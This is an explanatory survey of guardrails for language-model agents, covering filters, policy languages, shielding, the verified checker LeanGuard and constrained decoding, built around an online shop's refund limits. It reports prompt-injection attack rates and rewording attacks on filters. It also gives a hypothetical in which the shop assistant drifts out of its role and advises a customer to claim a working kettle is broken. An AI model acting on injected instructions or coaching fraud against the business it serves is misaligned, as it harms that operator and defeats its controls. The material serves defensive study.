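The simplest rule searches a message for forbidden words. NVIDIA uses such a filter in Cosmos, a family of models that generate video of physical scenes. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the filter reduces each word to its dictionary form, compares it with a fixed list, and rejects the whole prompt if any word matches. A guard model handles prompts whose harm depends on meaning.

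A regular expression is a pattern that matches many strings, such as any run of 16 digits. It works well for text with a fixed form, like card numbers, but poorly for detecting intent. A shop's filter that blocked the word "fake" would reject a customer's complaint about a fake brand-name kettle but let through a politely worded false claim.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how much rewording attacks weakens a pattern-based filter. The filter had eight patterns and blocked every original test attack of the two kinds it targeted. After a language model reworded 60 prompt templates in five ways each, the filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for attempts to override the target model's safeguards and by 25 for attempts to extract its system prompt.

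Numeric limits, such as a cap on reply length and a maximum of five requests per second, were just as effective when requests were reworded, because rewording doesn't change the number of requests. No sensitive information leaked under these limits, but only because the rate limit ended the test before the leaking step. Maiorano used small simulated services, so the exact figures may not apply to real products.

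### Scripted dialogue flows

A developer can also script what an assistant does when a certain kind of request arrives. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, present NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for this, in which developers write the scripts, or flows, in a language called Colang. The toolkit sits between the user and the model and works in three stages:

1. A language model gives the user's message a short label, such as "ask for a refund". To guide it, the toolkit finds the developer's most similar examples and adds them to the prompt.
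2. If the label matches a flow, the software takes the next step from that flow. Otherwise, the model chooses the next step.
3. The model writes a reply that carries out the step.

Only the second stage applies a rule, and only when the label matches. If the model labels "I want my money back" as a complaint, the refund flow doesn't start. The survey *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise links the toolkit's effectiveness to its search for similar examples.

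The model was deliberately left free to improvise, so that if a travel company had scripted bus bookings, the model could handle a flight booking in a similar way. But the script therefore gives no protection in cases the developer did not foresee.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the labels on 77 kinds of banking request. Even fairly small models could guide conversations this way, but they needed at least three examples per label to perform well. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced so many variants of the labels that approximate matching worked better than exact matching. The researchers advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

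### Policy languages for agents

Tool calls are easier for code to check than conversation, because the tool's name and arguments arrive as separate fields. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for rules about such calls. Each rule has a trigger, one or more checks, and an action to take if all the checks hold.

In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A new colleague might also be called Bob, so the rule reads:

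- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer;
- check: the recipient is not a verified family member;
- enforce: ask the user to confirm.

The rule could instead stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option leaves the decision to a model, so it offers less certainty than the other three.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the code that decides who is a verified family member. If that code compares only first names, the wrong Bob can receive the money without triggering a confirmation.

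Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, in up to 79% of cases. It carried out no hazardous tasks once the rules were added, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the rule language can express the right rules, not that developers will think of them in advance. Checking the rules took one to three milliseconds, in runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds.

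OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A person can spot both kinds of mistake by reading the rules, which would be much harder with a classifier's weights.

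Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made a commercial version generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules apply at a gateway between agents and their tools. Staff can write them in ordinary language, and the service converts them into Cedar, a policy language. The gateway blocks everything the policies don't permit, but AWS notes that this applies only to traffic routed through the gateway.

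A standard Cedar policy uses only the current request. This makes it easier to audit, because the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026). But such a policy cannot describe a sequence of requests. The shop could enforce its daily limit this way only by looking up the running total and supplying it with each request.

AWS has since added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events, such as an approval or a running total. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only the history of its policy session. If a session covered a single conversation, a customer could get around the shop's daily limit by starting a new conversation. The shop would need either a session that covers the customer's whole day or a total kept in its own database.

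### Shielding

To enforce some rules, a checker has to account for what could happen later as well as what has already happened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. A checker that tested only whether the next move would take the car over the edge would allow every move until it was too late to brake.

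A shield is a separate checker that permits only actions after which the system can still stay safe, and otherwise leaves the system alone. Engineers compute it in advance from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the possible states of the system into three groups:

- In an unsafe state, the harm has already happened.
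- In a dangerous state, the environment could force the harm, whatever the agent does.
- In a safe state, the agent can always avoid the harm.

To find the dangerous states, the engineers work backwards. They start with the set *D*₀ of unsafe states and repeatedly enlarge it:

*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ ∪ {*s* : for every action *a*, some response by the environment leads from *s* into *D*ₖ}

They stop when the set no longer grows. The shield then allows an action only if every possible response leads to a state outside the set. This keeps a delivery drone in a crosswind from flying close to a building, even when the next move would not cause a collision.

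Some risk is sometimes unavoidable, so a shield may tolerate a small probability of harm within a fixed number of steps. The total risk can then exceed the limit even if the shield checks each step correctly. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent whose total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. At each step it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. A shield that counts only future risk allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose harmless actions afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action at all four steps, its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

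The shop's refund limit does not need this kind of planning, because refusing a refund never raises the day's total. The checker only has to compare each call with the refunds already made. Planning matters when refusing can also cause a violation. If the shop had promised replacements to three customers and had three kettles left, a checker would have to block the sale of any of them, even though the sale would look harmless on its own.

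A shield's guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the environment is, and conversations are hard to model accurately. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* describes a system in which a second model checks each candidate reply and can filter it, have the first model write another, or redirect the conversation. The system offers no absolute guarantee, because the second model has to estimate how the conversation is going, and social norms are hard to define exactly.

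### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) applies formal methods to the tool calls of language-model agents. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each call goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes an ordinary tool call, which the software treats as untrusted.
2. An adapter, a program that connects LeanGuard to the company's systems, collects the relevant facts from the company's own records. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note saying that the customer has approved a payment has no effect.
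3. LeanGuard evaluates the policy using those facts and the history of earlier events.
4. If the policy allows the call, LeanGuard records it as pending before the tool runs, and records the outcome afterwards.

A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. A permit authorizes a class of actions, and LeanGuard denies any action without one. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold. A forbid blocks an action outright. With *p*, *r* and *f* standing for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call, the decision is

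allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors

At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and every check must run without error. A broad permit therefore cannot override an unmet requirement.

Conditions on past events use three operators. "Previous" means that a condition held at the last relevant event, "once" means that a matching event happened earlier, and "since" means that a condition has held continuously from an earlier event onwards. A policy can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events involving the same customer, conversation or order.

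LeanGuard fails closed when evidence is missing. Suppose a forbid rule blocks refunds to accounts under fraud review, and the review record does not load. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and stops the call. A checker without this safeguard might conclude that there is no review and issue the refund.

### The shop's refund rules

The shop could write its limit and confirmation requirement in the same form. Let *c* be the logged-in customer, *o* the order and *x* the proposed refund in dollars. Let *T* be the total of *c*'s refunds today, by the shop's clock, including pending ones.

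- **Permit:** the tool is the refund tool, and order *o* belongs to *c*.
- **Requirement, daily limit:** *x* > 0 and *T* + *x* < 200.
- **Requirement, confirmation:** within the last ten minutes, *c* confirmed a refund of exactly *x* for order *o*, and no earlier call has used that confirmation.
- **Forbid:** *c*'s account is under fraud review.

Suppose a customer received a $120 refund for a lamp this morning. In the afternoon, the customer asks for $45 back for a broken kettle and then $40 for a toaster, and presses a button to confirm each refund.

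| Check | Kettle, $45 | Toaster, $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Order belongs to the customer | Yes | Yes |
| Total for the day is under $200 | Yes: 120 + 45 = 165 | No: 165 + 40 = 205 |
| Matching, unused confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| Account under fraud review | No | No |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The layer has to add the $45 to the total before it sends the kettle refund to the payment system. If both calls arrived together and the layer updated the total only after the first payment finished, it would compare each refund with the morning's $120 and allow both. If the payment system doesn't respond, the $45 should stay in the total, because the money may already have moved.

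When the layer blocks the toaster refund, it can report which rule the request failed. The assistant can then offer to pass the request to a staff member, which is useful because this customer may well be honest.

With a confirmation button, no one has to decide whether "fine, do that" refers to this exact refund. If a company accepts confirmation in conversation, a person or a model has to interpret it, and their mistakes carry over into the rule's decisions. In the LeanGuard experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and some of its confirmations were wrong.

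### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues defined their policy language twice, once as a program that evaluates policies and once as an independent logical definition of what a policy means. They proved that, for every policy and every history, the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the definition. This rules out programming errors such as reading the history in the wrong order. Lean checks the proofs when the developers build the policy, so LeanGuard needs no new proof for each call.

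The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **The evidence is true.** If the shop's database omits a refund, *T* will be too low.
- **Every consequential call passes through the checker.** If the assistant can also issue gift cards with a tool that bypasses LeanGuard, the refund limit does not cover them.
- **The policy is correct.** If the owner types 2,000 instead of 200, LeanGuard will faithfully enforce the wrong limit.

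The policies for the main test, τ²-bench, contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped draft the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the written policies that software can enforce on tool calls.

### Results in customer service

The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each model did every task under three conditions: without LeanGuard, with LeanGuard giving only a refusal, and with LeanGuard also naming the failed rule and giving a hint.

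| | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success, all tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, retail only | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Runs flagged by a language-model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard carries out only calls its policy allows. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2.0%. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not check customers' confirmations afterwards. The rate was 3.6% for the smallest model and 1.1% for the largest, so today's leading models might break these rules even less often. LeanGuard's main advantage over a better model is certainty about the calls its policy covers.

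The 3.8-point fall in task success with bare refusals was statistically significant, while the 1.8-point fall with feedback was not. These figures are averages across domains. With feedback, success rose slightly in air travel and telecoms but fell by 7.9 points in retail, the domain closest to the shop. One retail rule let the agent modify each order only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The rule stopped 158 calls and may explain part of the fall in retail.

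The judge was the largest of the five models, and it used the whole written policy, including parts that the Lean rules left out. Some of its flags identified real gaps in the rules, but others were mistakes because the judge lacked some of the records that LeanGuard used.

Across the two guarded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls:

| Category | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | 572 | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation |
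| Invalid invocation | 551 | Calling a tool that only the customer can use |
| Temporal incompatibility | 411 | Acting before checking who the customer is |
| Policy prohibition | 313 | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| State incompatibility | 157 | Cancelling a flight that has already departed |
| Fault in the adapter | 72 | The adapter could not handle the precision of a price |

These numbers add up to 2,076 because a call that breaks rules in several categories counts in each. In the 72 adapter faults, LeanGuard stopped the call because of a problem in its own software, which is a drawback of failing closed.

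LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls, but that count overstates the harm it prevented, because agents often repeated a call after a refusal and many of the calls would have failed anyway. In the unguarded runs, none of the 312 invalid invocations changed anything. Feedback cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents also met the missing requirement and then properly carried out 48 denied actions, up from 34.

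Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. In a replay of the refusals, this worked for 88 of the 252 caused by wrong argument values, and the search typically took 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the correction sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections during the test. A correction may also need the customer's agreement, as it would if the toaster refund were reduced to $34.99 to meet the shop's limit.

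Without a guardrail, a call that broke LeanGuard's rules took effect in 2.0% of runs. Two other guardrails tested on the same tasks did not change that rate significantly. It was 1.6% with ToolSafe, a learned guard that gives feedback on tool calls, and 2.6% with Progent, which enforces permission rules. The comparison favors LeanGuard because its own policy defines what counts as a violation.

### Results under attack

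The second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can make an agent do harm through prompt injection, placing instructions in text that the agent reads. With LeanGuard and feedback, the attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect attacks, which reach the agent through sources such as a tool's output. But the agent's success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

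Much of this loss comes from the permissions the researchers chose. They let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything, so honest bookings failed for the same reason as malicious ones. The guarded agents completed no benign tasks in travel, finance or law. Telecoms tasks rarely required changes, and benign success there barely changed (75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it), while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

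The agents solved 1,918 benign cases without LeanGuard but not with it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard first intervened by refusing to register a patient, and in another 810 by refusing a change the agent had no permission or approval to make. These two groups make up 94% of the cases. In another 103, a call first failed some other check, often because LeanGuard could not determine what the call would do. LeanGuard never intervened in the remaining 13.

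Wider permissions would let agents complete more of the benign tasks, but would probably also let more attacks through. The low attack rate and the low benign success rate therefore both reflect the read-only setup, and the study did not test how the two would change together if permissions were widened. The method is still partly responsible for the failed benign tasks, because it denies everything by default, so each forgotten permission causes a task to fail. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because they exclude 1,336 unguarded and 1,832 guarded runs that the benchmark could not score.

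In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent made no call that changed anything. The harm was in the reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details under a false pretext. For attacks that the benchmark judged only by the text of the reply, LeanGuard reduced the success rate just from 41.0% to 30.2%. The shop's refund rules likewise can stop an improper payment but not prevent the assistant from falsely telling a customer that a refund has gone through.

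## Schemas and constrained output

A refund rule can compare an amount with a limit only if the call contains an amount, as a number, in the right field. That is the shop owner's first requirement, and a schema can express it. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format for structured data, and JSON Schema is a widely used language for describing what a piece of JSON may contain. A schema for the refund call could look like this:

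```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$"},
    "reason":   {"enum": ["broken", "delivery_late", "wrong_item"]},
    "amount":   {"type": "number",
                 "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "exclusiveMaximum": 200},
    "currency": {"enum": ["USD", "CAD"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "reason", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
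}
```

The order number must have six digits, and the amount must be between 0 and 200. The reason must be one of three codes, set by an "enum", which is a list of permitted values. The call must contain all four fields and nothing else.

An operator can enforce the schema by checking the finished call and asking for another if it fails, or by preventing the model from writing an invalid call.

### Checking the call and asking again

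In the first approach, the harness passes the finished call to a validator, ordinary code that compares it with the schema. If the call fails, the harness sends the model the error message and prompts it for a new call, up to a maximum number of attempts.

If each attempt is valid with probability *v*, independently of the others, getting a valid output takes 1/*v* attempts on average, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *v*)^*k*. With *v* = 90%, three attempts all fail once in 1,000 times. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a Llama model with a billion parameters produced valid output without any enforcement. The model succeeded on 90% of schemas for function calls, but on only 13% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields. Retries help less than the formula suggests, because a model that gets a schema wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

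A case study on the JSON Schema website describes retrying as expensive, slow and unreliable. The case study is about .txt, a company that sells the alternative, but the criticism is fair for complex schemas. For a refund call with four fields, an occasional retry adds little expense or delay. Retrying also works with any model, and the harness can add checks that a schema cannot express, such as whether the order exists.

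### Validator libraries and the PLLuM deployment

Guardrails AI is an open-source library for this kind of checking. Its hub offers hundreds of ready-made validators, and developers can add their own functions and classifiers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the library. The system places a component named Guard between the PLLuM family of Polish language models and their users.

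Guard combines word lists and patterns with three classifiers, for harmful, erotic and aggressive text. A separate detector replaces personal data with placeholders. When a reply fails a check, Guard's options depend on how much the user has already seen:

- If Guard holds back the whole reply, it can send the model a repair prompt, check the revised text, and deliver only the corrected version.
- If the reply streams to the user, Guard checks and releases it one sentence at a time. It cannot rewrite sentences that the user has already read, so at the first violation it stops the stream and sends a refusal.

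A tool call suits the first mode, because the harness needs the complete call before it can run the tool anyway.

Guard was 94% accurate on a test with 1,000 disallowed and 600 allowed items. The detailed figures suggest it missed about 8% of the disallowed items and blocked about 5% of the allowed ones. The aggression classifier was the weakest. On its own test set, about a third of the texts it flagged were not aggressive.

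In a library like this, a schema validator and a classifier both return a pass or a fail, but retrying affects them differently. Suppose a model under attack writes a forbidden reply half the time, and a classifier misses 8% of forbidden replies and blocks 5% of acceptable ones. Without retries, a forbidden reply reaches the user in 0.5 × 8% = 4% of cases. If the harness retries once after each block, the share rises to about 5.9%, because the retry gives the model another chance to write a forbidden reply that the classifier misses. A repair prompt that makes the second attempt safer could offset this. A correct schema validator doesn't have this problem, since it rejects an invalid call on every attempt.

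### Constrained decoding, step by step

The second approach acts at token selection. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe it as moving through a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for getting from one to the next. For the refund call, one state might stand for "inside the order number, three digits written". The process has five steps:

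1. **Compile.** Before the model writes anything, the software translates the schema into a state machine. If the structure can nest to any depth, it uses a grammar instead, because a state machine has only a fixed number of states.
2. **Find the permitted tokens.** In the current state, a token is permitted if at least one valid output can still follow it. Testing the whole vocabulary every time would be slow, so Willard and Louf build an index that lists the permitted tokens for each state.
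3. **Mask.** The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. **Pick a token and move to the next state.** The software repeats steps 2 to 5 until the output is complete.

Write *p*(*t*) for the probability that the model gives to token *t*, and *V* for the set of permitted tokens. The probability after masking, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, define it, is

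*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*)/*Z* if *t* is in *V*, and 0 otherwise, with *Z* = Σ *p*(*t*) over all *t* in *V*.

Suppose the assistant has just written the opening quotation mark of the currency field. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| USD | 0.50 | Yes | 0.78 |
| $ | 0.30 | No | 0 |
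| US | 0.10 | Yes | 0.16 |
| dollars | 0.06 | No | 0 |
| CAD | 0.04 | Yes | 0.06 |

Here *Z* is 0.64. The token "US" is allowed because "D" can still follow, even though "US" is not itself a permitted currency. A model's tokens often cover only part of a unit in the grammar, or several units at once. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in grammar-constrained decoding software.

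The mask ensures that every unfinished call can still become valid, but not that the model will finish it. If the call reaches a length limit first, the harness receives incomplete JSON.

Model providers now offer constrained decoding as a setting. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, turning on strict mode for a tool guarantees that Claude's inputs match the tool's schema. The shop could therefore use constrained decoding with a rented model, but it could not add its own mask.

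### Speed and coverage

Masking can slow a model down or speed it up. Geng and colleagues timed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on function-call schemas. It took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, about 30 with the llama.cpp and Outlines engines, and 6.4 with another engine, Guidance. Much of a JSON object, such as the field names, is fixed in advance, and Guidance writes those parts without running the model.

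Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a schema, while Guidance and llama.cpp needed at most 0.05 seconds because they work out the constraints during generation. The engine from *XGrammar* (2024) compiles while the model reads the prompt, which hides most of the delay. These measurements date from January 2025, and the software has changed since. For example, *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a newer engine for agents.

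Engines also differ in how much of JSON Schema they support. Geng and colleagues distinguish between the schemas that an engine accepts and those for which it then delivers valid output within a time limit:

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | 100–500 fields: accepted | 100–500 fields: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
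| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's row is not directly comparable with the others because its results come from a different model. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts rather than invalid outputs. OpenAI rejected most of the complex schemas but produced valid output for nearly all those it accepted. Rejecting a schema is safer than returning invalid output because a developer who gets an error message can simplify the schema.

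It is more dangerous when an engine accepts a schema but ignores part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar allowed some invalid data in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Guidance rejected schemas outright more often, with errors in 25 categories compared with XGrammar's three. If an engine ignored the upper limit on the amount, the shop's assistant could write a call for $900 even with constrained decoding. Running an ordinary validator on the finished call would catch this with almost no extra computation.

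### How masking distorts what the model writes

A mask allows any token that can still lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. This can greatly change which valid output the model produces.

Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, and the prompt does not list the shop's reason codes. The model starts the reason field with "deliver" 90% of the time, usually to write "delivered broken", which the schema forbids. Only 1% of the outputs that start with "deliver" end in the valid code "delivery_late". The other 10% of the time, the model writes "broken", which is valid.

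Without a mask, the model produces a valid output starting with "deliver" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with "broken" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So about 8% (0.009/0.109) of valid outputs start with "deliver". The mask permits both openings, so they keep their original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Once the model has written "deliver", the mask leaves only one possible ending.

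| Reason in the call | One attempt without a mask | Retrying until valid | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |
| delivery_late | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

With masking, the shop would record 90% of such broken kettles as late deliveries, even though the calls would be valid. Retrying would give the right code far more often but take about nine attempts on average.

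Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking can distort a model's output in this way. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the effect as amplifying improbable outputs. The distortion can occur even when the model has no preference between outputs. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Parser Already Knows*, where a model writes five binary digits at random and the grammar permits 17 strings, only one of which starts with 0. Masking produces that string half the time, instead of one time in 17.

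The exact correction is to choose each token with a probability proportional to

*p*(*t*) × *c*(*t*),

where *c*(*t*) is the probability that the output would end up valid if the model continued from *t* without a mask. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses the name "expected future grammaticality" for this quantity. In the kettle example, *c* is 0.01 for "deliver" and 1 for "broken". Ordinary masking treats every positive *c* as if it were 1.

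Computing *c* exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, which is impractical, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record whether each one is valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser state, which the masking software already tracks. On two kinds of formal language, including database queries, this brought the outputs four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking alone, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking alone, compared with up to 20 times as long for an earlier method that corrects the distribution by repeated sampling. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead retrains the language model with the mask switched on, using rewards for complete outputs.

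A simpler remedy is for the shop to list the reason codes in the prompt. If the model then nearly always writes a valid code, *c* is close to 1 for every likely token, and masking changes very little.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can never make the correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. The kettle example is consistent with this, since "broken" stays at 10%. But the proof compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt and treats an invalid output like any other wrong answer. For a control layer, a valid but wrong code is worse than an invalid one, because the harness can catch the invalid code while the wrong one goes straight into the shop's records. In 89.1% of cases in the example, masking turned an error the harness would have caught into one it would miss.

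### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether models reason less well when they have to answer in a set format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that several models solved fewer mathematics problems and puzzles in formats such as JSON than in ordinary prose, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. One cause was that JSON replies could put the answer before the reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's always did so in a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, so the model answered without working anything out first. On classification tasks, JSON did about as well as prose and sometimes better, possibly because it limited the choice of answers.

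In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. One JSON prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't mention JSON or describe any tool. When Kurt repeated the tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output did slightly better than unstructured output on all three reasoning tasks. For example, accuracy on the last-letter puzzle was 77% with structure and 73% without.

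*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) reproduced Kurt's conclusion for Llama but got a different result with GPT-4o-mini. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in prose and 90% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in prose and 66% with the schema. Poor prompts therefore explain only part of the original finding.

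*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, two things that early studies often changed together. It tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the mask. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 showed it before any masking. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and on average they did slightly better.

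*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this. Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. But the schema also required fields for the known values, the approach, and a check of every step, and many of Haiku's replies ran out of space before they were complete. When Fan asked for the same content in prose, Haiku scored 80.7%.

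Running out of tokens doesn't explain every case, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Fan concludes that following a format takes up capacity that a model near its limits needs to solve the problem. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show what happens inside the models.

Fan's most relevant result for agents is that GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems when it could reason freely, but only 10% when it had to reply with a function call. In those calls, it wrote the arguments without any reasoning. When the tool was optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%.

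Constraints can also improve accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that masked models consistently did better than unmasked ones when the prompt and format were held fixed. Restricting the type or length of the answer helped more than enforcing its format, with gains of up to 17.4%. For instance, in the last-letter puzzle, the mask allowed only answers with the right number of letters. Forcing the model to begin with a particular line of reasoning had mixed results.

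Other studies of enforcement found both gains and losses:

- *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut that of Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%.
- *The Constraint Tax* (2026) examines small models. By Fan's account, strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points.
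- *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that small models gained more than large ones from constraints, provided that the constraint fitted the code they were meant to write.

Nguyen's proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, so it does not rule out losses from enforcement. A mask that also covers the reasoning can change what the model works out.

The two sides largely agree on the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and apply the format afterwards. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. Reasoning first doesn't require a second call to the model. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switches on the mask.

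The shop's refund call is short and contains no reasoning, so the format should do little harm. But if a customer returns two items from a discounted set of five, the assistant has to calculate a partial refund. The shop should let it do this in ordinary text before it writes the call.

### What a valid call does and does not guarantee

A call that conforms to the schema has the right fields, the right types and permitted values. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, this removes errors such as malformed JSON, missing fields and inconsistent types. Invalid invocations were common in the LeanGuard experiments, accounting for 551 of the 1,702 stopped calls, although a schema would not have caught all of them.

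Conformity does not show that the contents are true, that anyone authorised the action, or that the purpose is honest. The following call passes the shop's schema:

```
{"order_id": "204817", "reason": "broken",
 "amount": 120.00, "currency": "USD"}
```

Suppose the customer has already received a $120 refund that morning, so this one would bring the day's total to $240. The customer has asked how much the refund for the kettle would be but has not confirmed it. The kettle works perfectly, but when the customer asked earlier which reason the shop would find hardest to check, the assistant recommended "broken". By then, after a long conversation, the assistant had stopped representing the shop and was advising the customer on how to get around it. Every field in the call is valid, but the call exceeds the daily limit and lacks the required confirmation, and the conversation behind it breaks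 the rules on fraud and on keeping to the role.

Adding fields does not necessarily help. The shop could require a "confirmed" field and permit only the value "true". With constrained decoding, the mask would remove every alternative, so the assistant would write "true" whether or not the customer had agreed. Evidence of confirmation has to come from the shop's own records, such as a logged button press.

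A schema can carry some of that trusted information if the harness builds it afresh for each conversation. The order field could accept only the logged-in customer's own orders, rather than any six digits. The assistant could then never refund a stranger's order, whatever the conversation contained. The engine would have to compile a new schema each time, which favours an engine that compiles quickly. The distortion from masking could also return. If the broken kettle was ordered on a spouse's account, every order on the list is wrong, so the assistant must also be able to make no call.

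## What learned layers, rules and schemas can each guarantee

A call can match its schema and still break the shop's other four requirements. Whether another layer could stop it with certainty depends on what a check run before an action can enforce. Ray treats this as a mathematical question, and the answer depends on whether ordinary code can establish the facts in a rule or a model has to judge them.

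### What a gate can enforce exactly

The gate in this theory decides before an irreversible action takes effect. It knows the sequence of actions already carried out, *u*, and the proposed action, *a*. A policy is a set of permitted sequences. A finite sequence is "bad" if nothing that happens later could bring it back within the policy. For example, once a refund has taken a customer's total for the day to $205, no later action can undo the violation. The gate follows one rule:

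block *a* ⇔ *u* followed by *a* is bad.

A gate should be sound, meaning that no bad sequence ever occurs, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a sequence that complies. Ray proves that a gate can be both if and only if the policy is a safety policy, meaning that every violation contains a first bad moment, and the gate has enough memory to recognise that moment. The daily limit meets both conditions if the gate keeps a running total for each customer and day.

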